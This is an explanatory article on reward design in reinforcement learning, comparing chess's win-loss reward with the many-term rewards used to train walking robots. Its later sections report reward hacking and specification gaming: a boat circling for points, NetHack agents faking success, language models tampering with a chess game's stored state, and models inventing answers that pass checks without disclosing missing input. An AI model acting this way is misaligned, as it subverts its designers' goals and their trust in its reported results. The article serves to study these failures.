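# Reward function design in reinforcement learning: why walking robots are harder to specify than chess

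## What a reinforcement learner is told

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings a larger total. Nobody shows it the right action, so the rewards are its only guidance. Reward function design means choosing the rule that computes the rewards, which is much harder for some tasks than for others.

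The reward for chess is simple to specify. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained the program AlphaZero on one number per game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and after four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program of the time.

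A robot learning to walk commonly gets a reward formula with many terms. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-legged robot that learned to cross rough ground using a reward that added up nine weighted terms at every step. Rewards for humanoids have often had more than twenty terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), which presents its own reward of fewer than ten terms as minimalist. These formulas are longer than the one for chess, even though most people walk without thinking and few play chess well.

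### States, actions and returns

The same terms describe both tasks. The *state* is the situation at a given step. In chess, this is the position on the board and whose turn it is; for a robot, it is the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt and motion of the body, and the ground underfoot. An *action* is what the learner does next, such as making a legal move or sending a set of commands to the motors. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. A robot's policy works from sensor readings, which leave out parts of the state, such as how slippery the floor is. After each action, the state changes and the learner receives a *reward*, which is always a single number, even when it is calculated from many terms.

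An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and *termination* is the event that ends it. The rules of chess determine when a game ends, but walking has no natural end, so engineers have to choose one. Rudin and colleagues ended an episode when the robot's body hit the ground, or after 20 seconds if it didn't. A fall stops the walk, whereas the time limit is a convenience of training. A learning algorithm that treated them alike would value a robot still walking at 20 seconds as though no more reward could follow. Rudin and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the reward that would have followed to each episode that timed out.

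Training does not try to make the next reward large. It tries to make the *return* large, which is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. Most tasks involve chance, so the formal goal is the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over many episodes. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, explains that discounting by γ is the same, in expectation, as adding up undiscounted rewards in a world that ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

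Suppose a robot simulation lasts three time steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the robot can move in two ways. It can lunge, which earns rewards of 3, then 1, then −2 as it topples, or it can walk steadily and earn 1 at each time step.

- Lunging: 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−2) = 2.28
- Stepping steadily: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71

Steady stepping has the higher return, although the lunge's reward at the start is three times as large. With a discount of 0.5, the lunge has the higher return, 3.00 compared with 1.75 for the steady walk. The rewards are the same under both discounts, so the discount is part of the specification too.

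The same is true of termination. If the reward for each step were −1 instead of +1, three steady steps would return −2.71, while a fall on the first step that ended the episode would return −1, so training would favour falling.

In practice the discount for walking is closer to 1 than in this example, because each time step is short. Seo and colleagues found that 0.97 helped when the robot only had to follow a commanded speed, and that 0.99 helped when it had to reproduce a recorded human movement such as a dance. At fifty time steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 22 per cent of its value with a discount of 0.97 and about 61 per cent with 0.99.

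### Why returns have to vary

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, as in chess. It is the extreme case of a *sparse reward*, which is zero at almost every step. A *dense reward* gives a signal at nearly every step. For example, a robot might receive more reward the closer its speed is to the commanded speed.

A reinforcement learner improves by comparing attempts. It makes many of them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the actions that went with higher returns. When all the returns are equal, the algorithm can't tell which actions to favor. For example, a robot might earn 1 for crossing a room and 0 for anything else. Its first policy sends near-random commands to the motors, and it falls within a second. After a thousand such falls, every return is zero, and the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy. Even if one attempt made some progress, staggering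 forward three paces before falling, its return would also be zero, so the algorithm would not favor the actions that produced it.

One difficulty is *exploration*, because the learner has to stumble on a rewarded situation before the reward can have any effect. Even then it faces *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which of its many actions produced the result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that most decision problems take a long time to finish and provide little feedback, which makes it hard to tell luck from skill. Their example is a small maze in which the learner makes a choice in every state, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. The later choices are also followed by success or failure, even though they have no effect on which occurs.

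A walking robot is hard to train with a single reward at the end of each episode. A 20-second episode at fifty steps a second contains a thousand actions, and the reward would have to be divided among all of them. With a discount of 0.97 per step, it would count for less than a trillionth of its full value at the first step. Chess also gives a reward only at the end, but AlphaZero's training used the result of the game as the target for every position in it, with no discount.

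### Correct rewards and learnable rewards

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the computable number that stands in for it during training. In chess the two can match. Van Roy (2025) observes in his lecture notes *Reward Learning* that a chess player cares about positions before the end only as a means to winning, so a reward of 1 for won positions, −1 for lost ones and 0 for all others captures the preference exactly. He thinks this is difficult and perhaps impossible in more complex domains, where there may be infinitely many states and specifying the worth of each would take more time and thought than anyone has. A person who hears "walk to the door" understands without being told that the robot shouldn't stamp, drag a foot or overheat its motors, but a proxy reward may omit these requirements.

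A proxy can be judged by whether it ranks behaviours correctly, so that the policy with the highest return is the one the designer wants, and by whether a learner can find that policy from its starting point. A reward can pass either test without passing the other.

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) shows that reward functions that eventually lead to the same policy can differ greatly in how soon a learner reaches it. The researchers call a reward correct if the policy that maximises its return is the target policy. They drew about ten million reward functions at random for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and about 5,000 of them, or 0.05 per cent, were correct. They then ran Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, for 10,000 steps on every correct reward and measured how soon the learner's preferred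 actions matched the target policy.

In a corridor of 60 cells, a learner starts at the left end and has to reach the right end. One reward function gives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere; another gives −1 for every step until the goal. Both specify the task correctly, since the best policy under either is to go straight right. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons argued in 1993 that, for tasks of this kind, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states under the step penalty. In their analysis, Q-learning begins with every estimate at zero. Each penalty lowers the estimate of the action just taken, which pushes the learner towards actions it has not yet tried. Under the goal reward, all the estimates stay at zero and the learner wanders until it reaches the goal by chance.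 Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the difference in their corridor.

A dense reward can still be hard to learn from. Sowerby and colleagues also built a reward with a value in every cell, but chose the values so that the best action was only slightly better than the next best. Learning went much worse with this reward than with a dense reward that had a carefully designed profile.

These are toy worlds, and tabular Q-learning differs from the methods that train robots. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result, from work on language models. It studies policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to raise its expected reward and are also the usual choice for training robots to walk. The paper separates two properties of a proxy reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the proxy ranks correctly. Reward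 variance measures how widely the proxy's scores spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance under the starting policy. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. It follows, at least for the simplified policies the paper analyses, that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, and slower than training on one that gets almost every comparison wrong. In the paper's experiments, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

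Variance also depends on the learner. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward can distinguish one model's outputs well and another's barely at all. Their theorems do not cover robots, but the thousand falls in the empty room are a similar case. A reward for crossing the room would distinguish competent walkers well, but it gives a beginner the same score for every attempt.

Dai says that accurate rewards are often easy to state in sparse form, but are then hard to learn from. Dense rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to state accurately, and a learner may pick up the wrong behaviour. He advises defining a reward that faithfully expresses the task, and only then adding help for learning. This advice is sound where a faithful reward already exists, but for walking, someone would have to write one first.

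### The standard training set-up

Nearly all the walking rewards in the following sections are used in simulation. According to *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), the standard approach is to train a policy in thousands of parallel simulations and then transfer it to the physical robot. Every simulated robot runs the same policy and resets after a fall, and the algorithm learns from their pooled experience. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports 4,096 copies and roughly 300 million steps for its expert walking policy, which at fifty steps a second comes to about ten weeks of walking. Seo and colleagues trained theirs in 15 minutes of real time on one graphics card. About fifty times a second, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts the target into a torque. The torque is one constant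 times the gap between the target and actual angles, minus another constant times the joint's speed. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller runs at 500 Hz, so it updates the torque ten times for each decision of the policy. The simulator never matches the hardware exactly, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. They prepare the policy for it by randomly varying friction, masses and motor behaviour during training and by pushing the simulated robots. Then they copy the policy to the real machine, often with no further training.

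When a robot is trained in simulation, the reward is used only there, so it can depend on quantities that a physical robot can't easily measure. Most walking rewards depend on the exact speed of the robot's body, which the simulator provides at every moment. Bohlinger and Peters point out that a physical robot cannot measure this speed onboard without an external motion-capture system or a well-calibrated estimator, which makes the usual reward awkward to compute when training directly on the hardware. They designed a replacement that needs only the robot's own motion sensor and rewards the robot for following a target acceleration. So far they have tried it only in simulation, with one robot at a time. Two models of humanoid learned to walk from under 14 minutes of experience each, after falling about 440 times.

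## The win-loss reward in chess and the conditions that make it work

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) lists the properties that make a task suitable for reinforcement learning. One is a clean way to define "a learnable, ungameable reward", meaning one that a program can learn from and can raise only by doing the task well. Irpan writes that two-player games have such a reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Van Roy makes a narrower claim, that chess is among a few "very limited domains" in which a designer can often write preferences down accurately.

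Van Roy's claim holds for chess, but Irpan's claim is too broad because some of the games described below, including one between two evenly matched teams, had rewards that programs could exploit.

### How one number per game becomes advice on every move

AlphaZero has a single neural network, which reads a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, v. This value estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 to +1. Before each move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. In training, it explored 800 lines of play per move, favouring moves to which the network gave high probabilities and using v to evaluate the positions it reached. It then chose a move at random, with a preference for those that the search had visited most.

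After the game, training changes the network in two ways. It pulls v towards the actual result, z, and it pulls the move probabilities, p, towards the shares of visits in the search, π. Silver and colleagues write the quantity that training makes small as

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term only keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The goal of chess enters this formula through z alone.

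If White wins a game, every position with White to move gets the target +1, and every position with Black to move gets −1. Some of these targets are misleading, since White may have played badly at move 20 and won only because Black blundered at move 40. But AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. Across that many games, similar positions sometimes lead to wins and sometimes to losses, and v settles near the average outcome. The search can then use v to estimate the value of any position and compare two moves long before the game ends.

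The method needs both wins and losses. A beginner who trained against Stockfish would lose every game, and a reward of −1 every time is no more useful than the 0 that the robot receives each of the thousand times it falls. AlphaZero avoided this through *self-play*, in which the latest version of the network played both sides. Each game with a winner therefore produced some positions with the target +1 and others with the target −1.

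If a player wins a share w of its games and loses a share l, the variance of its results is w + l − (w − l)². A beginner who beats a master once in a thousand games and loses the rest has a variance of about 0.004. A player who meets its equal, with no draws, has a variance of 1. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so the match stays even from random play up to superhuman play. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tested each new version against the previous best and adopted it only if it won more than 55 per cent of their games. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continually.

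Irpan suspects that two players who learn at the same pace keep challenging each other, whereas one who learns much faster specialises in beating a weak opponent. A very strong opponent can cause a similar problem. In a small combinatorial game that he and his colleagues studied, a program trained against a perfect player reached a high standard but did worse against an imperfect one, because it had never faced imperfect play.

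### Why AlphaZero gets nothing for captures

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises against giving a chess program a small reward for each capture, though such rewards seem natural because beginners learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the book, warns that a program rewarded for a sub-goal, such as capturing a pawn, may pursue it even if it loses the game as a result.

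A game from 1851 shows how this could happen. Adolf Anderssen, playing White against Lionel Kieseritzky, gave up a bishop, both rooks and his queen, then checkmated him with his remaining bishop and two knights. The standard piece values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. By that count, in the usual record of the game, Black captured 24 points' worth of pieces and White captured 3.

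Suppose a program receives 0.1 for each point it captures, on top of the reward for the result:

- Black, who loses: 24 × 0.1 − 1 = 1.4
- White, who wins: 3 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.3

Black scored higher under this reward, so a program trained on it would learn to play more like Black. Subtracting the pieces each side lost makes the problem worse, giving Black 1.1 and White −1.1.

A smaller reward for captures reduces the problem without removing it. At 0.02 per point, Black's captures earn 0.48, which is too little to make up for losing. But a program seldom knows which move wins, so it has to weigh chances. The difference between a win and a loss is 2, so the program would give up one percentage point of winning chances to take a pawn, and nine to take a queen.

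In chess the pieces run out, which limits the reward from captures. If a learner can repeatedly collect a reward for something that is only a means to its goal, a small mistake can do unlimited damage. Van Roy describes a model with three states. The learner spends a long time in a common state, passes through an intermediate state that gives a reward of −1 per step, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. If the learner spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and the goal gives a reward of 20, each loop earns 19 over an average of 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

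Suppose a designer notices that the intermediate state always comes before the goal, and gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. The loop then earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the learner stays there permanently. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result. Van Roy's notes state a theorem that, in this model, if the proxy reward reflects a state's future prospects to any fixed degree, however slight, the same failure follows once the goal is valuable and rare enough.

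A chess program with a win-loss reward can still take material into account. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played judged positions with a weighted sum of hand-written features, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The sum looks like a walking robot's reward, but Stockfish used it to predict who would win when the search couldn't reach the end of the game. An error in one of the weights makes the prediction worse but doesn't change what counts as winning. A program can also learn such values from the results of games. Silver and colleagues cite work by Don Beal and Martin Smith, whose program started with random values for the pieces and improved them by self-play alone.

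### Four conditions

The win-loss reward suits chess because four things are true of the game and of the way programs train on it:

- The result is all that anyone wants from the program.
- The program can read the result exactly from the board.
- The rules close off every other route to that result.
- A learner meets wins and losses often enough to learn from them.

Checkmate depends only on where the pieces stand, so recognising it takes no judgement. The rules also define when a game is drawn, for example after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's designers added a limit on length and counted any game that exceeded it as a draw. They also restricted the program to legal moves. The network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. The program can't move a rook diagonally or take back a blunder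 to improve its chances of winning.

Other games fail to meet one or another of these conditions, and they go wrong in different ways.

### Wins that take too long

Even in chess, some people want more than the result. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. In a forum thread called *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reported that version 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame but then gave pieces away for nothing in endgames it was winning. He said it started playing properly, and won, only when the fifty-move limit came close, and he compared this to torturing the losing side.

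This is one user's account, but it is the behaviour one would expect from this reward. If a position is a certain win with or without an extra rook, its value is +1 either way, so the reward does not favour keeping the rook. A contributor to another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, argued that the program played correctly under the rules it had. If speed mattered, he wrote, chess would award 1 point for winning in 100 moves, 1.1 for 90 and 1.2 for 80, and Leela would learn to give checkmate sooner.

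A discount would also favour early wins, but it would change how the program plays when the result is in doubt. With a discount of 0.99 per move, a certain win in 60 moves is worth about 0.55. A gamble that has a 70 per cent chance of winning in 10 moves, and otherwise draws, is worth about 0.63. The program would therefore choose the gamble and risk a draw in a game it was certain to win.

Leela's users and developers looked for gentler remedies. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread on the project's mailing list, Dietrich Kappe replied that the endgame results were quite good and only the aesthetics were poor. He suggested handing the last phase of the game to a conventional engine, or adding a small bonus for material and advancing pawns. He had once written a patch that added such a bonus, and he described the resulting play as "semi-pleasing".

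His third suggestion was a new network output, the "moves left head", which predicts how much of the game remains. Lc0 (2020) added support for it in version 0.25 to encourage shorter routes to a win and less "shuffling", or moving pieces without purpose. Haque (2021) lists it among the enhancements not in the original AlphaZero, along with an output that predicts the separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

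The developers kept the new preference weak. The settings Lc0 lists for a 100-game match against Stockfish capped the effect of the moves-left prediction at 0.1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

In Go, as in chess, the result doesn't capture everything people like to see. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a program that learns from results alone may give points away once it is safely ahead. KataGo, an open-source Go program, starts with the value of winning and adds a smaller term for the expected margin. In both games, the builders could treat the extra preference as a tie-breaker because they already trusted the main term.

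### A boat race with the wrong number

In the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and in 2016 researchers at OpenAI used those points as the reward, as was customary for video games at the time. They later wrote that they had assumed the score "would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race".

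The trained program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets instead of finishing the race. It timed each lap to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it still scored 20 per cent more than human players.

This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. The reward was computed correctly, but it counted points, while the designers cared about finishing places. Irpan suggests a reward of +1 for finishing within a given time and 0 otherwise, which is closer to the win-loss reward in chess. A game can easily detect a boat crossing a line, so the researchers could have rewarded the result itself instead of points. However, Irpan's reward is sparse, so an untrained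 program might never earn it.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, add that the fault lay in the environment as well as the scoring rule. Awarding points for targets along a path is a reasonable way to encourage a boat to follow it, provided the targets stay down once hit. Here the targets reappeared and the boat had a lagoon to circle in, so the same rule rewarded the program for staying where it was. They doubt that the circling would have emerged on a different track. A designer therefore has to check a proxy against everything that can happen in the environment, whereas in chess the result means the same thing in every position.

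### Winning by other routes

A checkmate on the board proves that a player has won only if legal moves were the player's only way to put it there. AlphaZero could only choose among legal moves. An AI agent that works on a computer can also open files and run commands, so it may be able to produce a checkmate by altering the game's files.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI agents, placed language models in a losing position against Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a substantial fraction of trials, these three tampered with the stored state of the game instead of accepting a loss. Two older models without this kind of reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,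 attempted something similar only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed.

The rules of chess were the same as AlphaZero's, but the set-up around the game let the models change the record of the position without making a legal move. The experiment also gave the models an instruction and did not train them on the result, so it shows how models already trained for other work behaved when they had a goal and a way to reach it outside the rules.

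Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) later tested the tendency more widely in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings outside chess in which a model can score highly through an action that its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model must complete a set of tasks, but the file that should describe one task is empty. The automatic check only tests whether every task has an answer in the right format. The researchers counted a model as gaming the task if it made up an answer that passed the check and didn't mention that the description was missing.

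Every leading model they tested did such things at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate rose in all four, by 32 to 170 per cent. For DeepSeek's pair, which includes the R1 model from the chess experiment, it rose by 56 per cent. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its task reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

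Programs that learn a game from scratch can also find ways to win outside the intended play, even when the reward is for actually winning. Dharna and colleagues report an account by Jakob Foerster of early experiments with small battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. The simulator then handed the units to the game's built-in player, which was fairly good and won the battles for them. Because the rewards rose during training, the researchers had thought that the agents were learning to fight. They had to change how the boundary worked.

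A matched opponent doesn't close these gaps either. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, blocks and ramps. As in chess, one side's success was the other's failure, and both sides learned together. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders took a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp into a corner at a particular angle and force it out through the wall, so that the seekers couldn't climb it. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

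The rewards correctly reflected whether the hiders stayed hidden or the seekers found them, but nobody had listed everything that was supposed to be impossible. The rules of chess define every legal move, while a physics simulator uses approximate equations that a learner can search for errors.

### Success too rare to learn from

NetHack is a text-based computer game from 1987 in which a player explores a dungeon. To win, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface, which is called Ascension. A program can detect Ascension as easily as checkmate. But Ascension is so rare, as Dharna and colleagues explain, that a reward for it alone gives a learner no usable signal.

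Suppose that a beginner had a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a game of NetHack. If it played 44 million games, as many as AlphaZero played of chess, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of winning even once. Self-play would not help, because NetHack has no opponent who starts out equally bad, and the dungeon is as dangerous in the first game as in the last. In chess, two players who move at random will sometimes reach checkmate by chance.

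Researchers therefore usually trained NetHack agents on the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a public 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters, making no progress towards the amulet. The designers had replaced a correct but too sparse reward with a dense one that measured something else, and the agents failed in the same way as the boat in the lagoon.

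A nearer goal can be reached often enough for an agent to learn from, but a program may not be able to detect it exactly. Another team, led by Martin Klissarov, set its agent the task of reaching the Oracle, a NetHack character who lives several levels down, and supplemented the reward with a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent passed the test for success in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier methods. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating it causes hallucinations, which make each monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success because it checked only the symbol there.

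Chess offers less to learn from as play improves. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, lost none and drew 72. The Lc0 project reports that Leela won 7 games against Stockfish, lost 19 and drew 74. When equal players draw a share d of their games, the variance of the results is 1 − d, so a program that drew 74 per cent of its games against itself would have a variance of 0.26. Silver and colleagues note a common belief that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If that is right, a perfect program would receive 0 in every game of self-play, but it would also have nothing left to learn.

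AlphaZero used the same method and the same kind of reward for Go and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, calls this a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games", and points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. The win-loss reward therefore carried over between games even though the learned skill did not. Chess, Go and shogi are all closed board games with a finite list of legal moves and a final result defined by the rules, and self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. The boat race and the dungeon are also games, but neither gave its learner a matched opponent, and in both the researchers ended up rewarding something other than success.

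## Why no single event defines good walking

The win-loss reward works for chess because the result is all anyone wants, the program can read it off the board, the rules allow no other way to reach it, and learners meet both wins and losses. To train a walking robot in the same way, an engineer would need an event that does the job of checkmate. The argument that no such event exists has four premises:

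1. Good walking combines several qualities, and no single event certifies them all.
2. Some of those qualities are hard to measure.
3. Most robots train in simulators, which are only models of the world, so success there may not carry over to a real floor.
4. An untrained robot falls at once and has no equally bad opponent to beat.

The premises don't depend on one another, so an engineer who gets round one of them still faces the other three.

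### Several qualities

A walking robot should keep to a given speed, stay upright, conserve its battery, move smoothly, limit wear on its gears, recover from a push and look acceptable to the people around it. A fall is the closest equivalent to checkmate because it is easy to recognise and clearly unwanted. But avoiding falls is not enough to define good walking, since a robot can do so by standing still or while stamping across the room at twice the necessary power.

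*No More Marching* (Dugar, Gadde and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers for moving a humanoid robot called Digit to a nearby spot and turning it to face a given direction. The study measured final distance from the target, heading error, time taken, number of footsteps and energy used. In one controller, a learned policy sent speed commands to a second learned policy. In simulation, this controller took 5 per cent less time than a hand-tuned version of the manufacturer's controller, but it used 11 per cent more energy and stopped 39 per cent further from the target. Which of the two walked better depends on how much the user values speed, energy use and accuracy. The researchers' own controller beat both on all five measures, so ranking it first required no such judgement.

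An engineer could define success as a single event by setting a threshold for each quality, such as reaching the door within ten seconds, without falling, and using less than 500 joules. The engineer would have to choose these thresholds, whereas the rules of chess define checkmate. A robot that uses 499 joules would succeed and one that uses 501 would fail, although nobody could tell them apart, and a robot that needs only 300 would get no extra reward. Each added threshold also makes success rarer for a robot that has just started learning.

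### Qualities that are hard to measure

Even speed is hard to measure on a physical robot, which is why Bohlinger and Peters based their reward on acceleration. Their method, STRIDE, turns a commanded speed into a reward in four steps:

- A target speed rises gradually towards the commanded speed, by at most 0.75 metres per second each second.
- The robot estimates its own speed by adding up the accelerations that its motion sensor measures.
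- If the estimate differs from the target speed, a formula sets a goal acceleration to close the gap, and pushes harder the longer the gap lasts.
- The robot earns more reward the closer its acceleration is to the goal.

The main term of the reward is

r = a(2g − a) / a²ₘₐₓ

where a is the measured acceleration, g is the goal and aₘₐₓ is the limit of 0.75. The method smooths a and g over about a quarter of a second, because a walking body speeds up and slows down within every step. If the goal is 0.5, a robot that matches it earns 0.44, while a robot that stands still earns exactly 0, so it has to start moving to earn anything from this term. At a steady speed the goal acceleration falls to zero, and a second term then rewards the robot for keeping its estimated speed close to the target.

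In simulation, the final policies walked at 0.48 metres per second when the commanded speed was 0.5. The robots learned to walk within 14 minutes, which the reward alone does not explain. Bohlinger and Peters also made the joints stiffer and trained on mirror images of the robot's experience. Without those two aids, the robot learned to walk within 83 minutes in only half of the runs.

The simulated motion sensor had no noise or bias, but Bohlinger and Peters expect a real sensor's errors to accumulate in the speed estimate. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared would make the estimate wrong by 0.6 metres per second after a 12-second episode, which is more than the commanded speed. The researchers used the simulator's true speed to check whether the robots were really walking. An earlier study, *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), estimated speed with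 rules of thumb whose assumptions did not always hold, though its robots still learned to walk.

Energy is also awkward because researchers use the name for different quantities. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) added up the squares of the motor torques, which are proportional to the heat lost in the motors. Dugar and colleagues multiplied each joint's torque by its speed, which gives mechanical work. A robot holding a deep crouch does no mechanical work because its joints are still, but its motors get hot. No sensor measures whether a gait looks acceptable.

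### Success in a model

Because of the sim-to-real gap, a policy that succeeds in the simulator can fail on a real floor. Dugar and colleagues report that their controller succeeded in every simulated trial but in only about 90 per cent of trials on the physical robot. It mostly failed by losing its balance on harder commands, such as a longer distance combined with a large turn. The researchers' real-world figures for time, footsteps and energy cover only the successful trials.

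Rudin and colleagues found one such error in their simulator, which used a neural network to imitate the robot's motors. At top speed, the network produced torques that a real motor can't deliver, so they added a torque limit that decreased as speed increased. Without this limit, a policy could have earned full reward for a jump the hardware couldn't perform. On the harder terrains, the physical robot still succeeded less often than the simulated one. It needed a motion-capture system to climb onto a box because the onboard software that estimated its position wasn't built for climbing.

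A simulator can detect exactly whether the simulated robot reached its target, but this is weaker evidence about the real robot than checkmate is about who won a chess game. Training on the physical robot would avoid this problem, but speed would be harder to measure. Every fall would wear the hardware, and someone would have to reset the robot.

### Beginners that never succeed

A toy calculation shows how rare success can be. Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and has to get all 50 right to stay upright for one second. If an untrained policy gets each decision right half the time, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about once in 10¹⁵ tries. With 4,096 simulated robots each making one try a second, the first success would take about 8,700 years on average.

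Real decisions are more forgiving than coin tosses, because many different commands may keep a robot upright and a later command can correct an earlier one. The odds also improve quickly with skill. In the same calculation, a policy that gets each decision right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 190 tries, which is often enough to learn from. An outcome reward can therefore improve a robot that already walks a little, but it gives a beginner almost nothing to start from. For this reason, Dugar and colleagues reject a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, calling the chance of reaching the goal by exploration alone "vanishingly small".

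Self-play can't help a robot learn to walk, because walking has no opponent. Engineers can partly replace it with a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. Rudin and colleagues adjusted each robot's terrain according to its progress, counting a terrain as solved if the robot finished within half a metre of its target. A curriculum can make steps lower and gaps narrower, but that doesn't help a robot that can't yet stand, since it will fall even on flat ground.

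### Race times and target positions

Finishing time seems to be a clear criterion for a race, but using it to reward ordinary walking would favour whatever gait was fastest. For comparison, Rudin and colleagues trained a policy with a similar incentive. They rewarded the robot at every moment for being close to a target, so it earned more by arriving sooner. They never ran this policy on the physical robot because its aggressive motions might have caused damage.

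Their own proposal comes closer to the reward for chess. They gave the robot a target between one and five metres away and six seconds to get there, and paid the task reward only during the last second:

r = 1 / (1 + d²)

Here d is the distance to the target in metres. The robot receives a reward of 1 at the target, 0.5 one metre away and 0.2 two metres away. It can choose its own route, speed and gait.

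Rewarding the robot for reaching a position on time worked much better than rewarding it for following a commanded speed. Rudin and colleagues looked for the hardest terrain each policy could cross in 95 per cent of simulated trials. The position reward raised the limit from 0.22 to 0.4 metres for stair height, from 0.15 to 1.2 metres for gap width and from 0.1 to 0.95 metres for pit depth. A robot that has to hold a steady speed loses reward whenever it slows down before a jump. It also has to trade speed against effort all the time, whereas a robot that only has to arrive on time can choose the easiest way to do so.

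These results are good evidence for outcome rewards in walking, but Rudin and colleagues could not use the position reward alone. They had to make several choices and additions:

- They paid the reward over a full second, because with too short a period the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. On a real robot, where no episode ends in mid-air, this would finish in a crash.
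- They penalised effort, collisions, abrupt commands and hard footfalls, so that the policy would work on the real machine.
- Early in training they rewarded any movement towards the target, and they removed this reward once the robot earned half the maximum for the task.
- They penalised standing still far from the target. With a discount of 0.99 at fifty steps a second, effort five seconds from now counts for only about 8 per cent of the same effort now, so a robot gains by waiting and then running. Their robot learned to do this.

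Training was also less stable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. Each successful policy learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, and turned round instead of stepping sideways or backwards.

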